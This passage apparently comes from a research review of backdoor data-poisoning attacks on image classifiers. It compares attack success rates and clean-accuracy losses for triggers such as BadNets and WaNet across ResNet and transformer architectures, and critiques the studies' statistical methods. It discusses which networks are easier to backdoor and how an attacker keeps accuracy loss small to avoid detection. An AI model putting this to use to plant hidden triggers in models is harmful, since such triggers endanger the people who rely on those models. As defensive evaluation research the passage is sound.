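Sampling error is very small in the other main comparisons. Yuan and colleagues used ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set. With the aligned 16-pixel square, DeiT-S leads ResNet-50 by 2.2 points, or about 16 standard errors. Even ResNet-50's half-point lead with the straddling square is nearly four standard errors.

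But this precision applies only to the particular models that Yuan and colleagues trained. Their table, like those of Doan and colleagues, gives one ASR for each network and trigger, without error bars. If retraining could move an ASR by a point, a half-point lead doesn't show that one network is easier to backdoor, however many images the test set contains.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports this variation for a convolutional network, ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and 5% of the images (2,500) poisoned each time. The ASR varied by less than half a percentage point for BadNets and Blended, which were both close to 100%. For WaNet it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%, and two of the five runs produced a weaker backdoor. That implies a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20 points. Two runs of the same ResNet could easily differ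 by 20 points under WaNet, which is more than many of the gaps reported between architectures.

Attack success also varies with which images are poisoned. Wu and colleagues write that repeating an attack with a new random selection often produces "large fluctuation". Using the same poisoned images for both networks makes a comparison fairer, but it still tests only one selection.

Few of these comparisons include repeated runs. Jha and colleagues averaged ten training runs for each result in their label-poisoning experiments, so their large gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Abad and colleagues ran ten trials of each of several defences against BadNets on a ResNet-18, with 0.5% of CIFAR-100 poisoned (250 images). Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR after the defence varied widely for more than half of them. Abad and colleagues recommend repeating every evaluation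 and reporting the mean with a measure of spread.

Single runs are especially unreliable near the threshold at which a network starts to learn a trigger. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), which studies models that learn by matching related inputs such as pictures and captions, used eight trials per setting when varying the poison rate. It also reports that the attack sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed with a small model.

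Random variation between runs could affect the result in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, where BadNets failed at a 1% poison rate on ViT-Tiny and ViT-Small but succeeded on ViT-Base. If size made no difference and every run had a one-in-three chance of success, the two smaller networks would fail and the largest would succeed in about 15% of experiments (⅔ × ⅔ × ⅓). Size is still the more likely explanation, particularly because DeiT-T also failed at 1%, but a few repeated runs with the same result would make the case much stronger.

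### A gap too large for seed noise

Tajalli and colleagues also trained three architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10, using the same optimiser and 200 epochs for each. BppAttack's trigger reduces the number of colour levels in an image. Adap-Blend is a variant of Blended designed to make poisoned images harder to separate from clean ones inside the network.

| Trigger | ASR on ResNet18 | ASR on VGG16 | ASR on ViT-Small |
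|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| WaNet | 98.5% | 99.4% | 22.1% |
| BppAttack | 99.8% | 59.5% | 3.5% |
| Adap-Blend | 53.9% | 64.6% | 83.5% |

WaNet's ASR on ViT-Small is 41 points below the worst of the five ResNet18 runs. Lee and colleagues found much the same on a Tiny DeiT trained from scratch, with an ASR of 27.4%. Two research groups have therefore seen small transformers resist WaNet by a margin that variation between ResNet seeds can't explain. Neither result shows how much a transformer's ASR varies between seeds, but it would have to vary a lot to close the gap.

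The Adap-Blend result goes the other way, with an ASR 30 points higher on the ViT than on ResNet18, but it is less reliable. The attack's ASR on ResNet18 was 53.9% with 2,500 poisoned images and 87.9% with only 150 (0.3% of the data). Because the attack did better with far less poisoned data, the result may be unstable, and the comparison needs repeating.

### What the attack costs in clean accuracy

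A victim who downloads a well-known network and fine-tunes it on ImageNet knows roughly how accurate it should be, and so has reason to investigate a drop of several points. A victim using a private dataset may have no such benchmark. Yet fewer than half of the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed report clean accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues report clean accuracy for every attack. With the aligned 16-pixel square, ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.2%, while DeiT-S's fell from 79.7% to 79.2%. The table shows how many points each network lost.

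| Trigger | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel square, aligned | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 24-pixel square at (0,0) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 32-pixel square, aligned | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 16-pixel square, straddling tokens | 0.7 | 2.9 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Overlay, ratio 0.02 | 10.4 | 7.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Overlay, ratio 0.04 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

These losses can change the ranking. With an overlay at a blend ratio of 0.04, both ResNets have a higher ASR than both DeiTs. But if the attack may lower clean accuracy by at most two points, the DeiTs are the easier targets, because both stay within that limit, with ASRs of 91.5% and 94.8%, and neither ResNet does.

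The result depends on how ASR and clean accuracy are weighted. Wu and colleagues score defences with a formula that gives a point of each equal weight. The equivalent score for attacks is the ASR minus the loss in clean accuracy. On that score, the ResNets still lead at a ratio of 0.04, but for the straddling square the order of the larger pair reverses, with ResNet-50 going from half a point ahead of DeiT-S to about one point behind. Equal weighting is hard to justify for attacks, though, because an ASR of 90% is nearly as useful to an attacker as 95%, while a five-point loss of accuracy could expose the attack.

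At a ratio of 0.02, ResNet-18's clean accuracy fell from 69.1% to 58.7%, so part of its 94.8% ASR may not depend on the trigger. The network may have learned a crude rule that also assigns some clean images to the target class. If such errors explain all the lost accuracy, the network wrongly assigns about one in ten clean images to that class. Researchers could check this by reporting how often the backdoored model assigns clean images from other classes to the target.

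Part of each loss in accuracy may come from extra training rather than the backdoor. Yuan and colleagues appear to compare the official pretrained models with models trained for an extra epoch, which could lower accuracy even if the training data were clean. ResNet-50 lost 3.2 points with a 24-pixel square but only 0.9 with a larger one, so results probably vary by a point or two between training runs. Fine-tuning each network on clean data for the same epoch would provide the missing baseline.

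Doan and colleagues found ASRs above 98% for WaNet on all five of their networks, but the attack appears to have reduced clean accuracy much more in some networks than in others. On Tiny ImageNet, the backdoored ViT had a clean accuracy of 86.5% under BadNets and 77.5% under WaNet, while ResNet18's figures were almost equal, at 68.7% and 68.2%. Doan and colleagues describe the backdoored transformers as about as accurate as clean ones, but that can hardly be true of both ViT results.

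The difference doesn't separate transformers from convolutional networks, however. BiT, a convolutional network, was five points less accurate under WaNet than under BadNets, and DeiT was four points less. These three are the most accurate networks in the comparison, so they had the most accuracy to lose. VGG11, the least accurate under both attacks, was three points more accurate under WaNet, so something besides the trigger probably varied between the runs.

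### Whether better classifiers learn triggers better

A well-trained network learns regularities in its training data, including the pairing of a trigger with a label, so a more accurate model might learn a backdoor better regardless of its architecture. Higher accuracy could also make the backdoor less effective, because the trigger must override stronger evidence for the true class.

In the main experiment by Subramanya and colleagues, ViT-Base was five percentage points more accurate than ResNet50 before the attack. Across their seven networks, clean accuracy and average ASR have a correlation of about 0.44, which could be due to chance with so few networks. CaiT and PatchConv are both about 82% accurate, but their average ASRs differ by 20 points. Differences in accuracy may explain some of the ranking, but they leave much of it unexplained.

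The models that Yuan and colleagues tested allow a better check, and differences in accuracy do not explain the gaps between them. In each pair of similar size, the DeiT is about three points more accurate than the ResNet and more sensitive to squares. But DeiT-T is four points less accurate than ResNet-50 and still has an ASR about two points higher for all three squares at (0,0). Accuracy does not explain the transformers' resistance to the faintest overlay either. DeiT-S, the most accurate of the four networks, had an ASR of 21.6%, while ResNet-18, the least accurate, had 94.8%.

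Unequal accuracy is a bigger problem in the from-scratch comparison by Tajalli and colleagues, where the clean ViT-Small reached only 80.6%, against 94.7% for ResNet18 and 93.5% for VGG16. The ViT's low accuracy can't be the whole reason WaNet failed on it, because the same architecture learned BadNets perfectly and Blended almost perfectly. But it could be part of the reason, if detecting WaNet's slight warp takes better-trained features than detecting BadNets' white square. Testing WaNet on a ViT trained to about 94% on the same data would settle this.

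### One source class or all of them

The main comparisons also differ in what they average over to compute an ASR. The table includes the standard error from sampling test images at an ASR of 50%, where that error is largest.

| Study | Source classes per backdoor | Target classes | Triggered test images per ASR | Standard error at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanya and colleagues | One | Ten, averaged | About 500 | 2.2 points |
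| Yuan and colleagues | All except the target | Apparently one | About 50,000 | 0.2 points |
| Doan and colleagues | All, probably including the target | Apparently one | 10,000 to 12,630 | 0.4 to 0.5 points |
| Tajalli and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | All | One | About 10,000 | 0.5 points |

Yuan and colleagues test nearly a thousand source classes, so one unusual source class would hardly affect their result, but an unusual target class could affect all of it. Subramanya and colleagues test ten target classes but only one source class for each. Tajalli and colleagues repeated four attacks on ResNet18 with two other target classes, and the ASR changed by less than a percentage point. This suggests that the choice of target class matters little on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poison rate, but it could matter more with a thousand classes or less poison.

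None of these definitions requires the network to classify the image correctly before the attacker adds the trigger. In the HTBA experiments by Subramanya and colleagues, ViT-Base classified 77.4% of the clean source images correctly and ResNet18 67.2%. When the source class was "wing" and the target class "goblet", ViT-Base classified 42% of the clean wing images correctly. An image that a network already misclassifies may be easier to push into the target class, which would inflate the ASR of weaker classifiers. Counting only images that both networks classify correctly without the trigger would remove this difference and could widen ViT-Base's lead in ASR over ResNet18.
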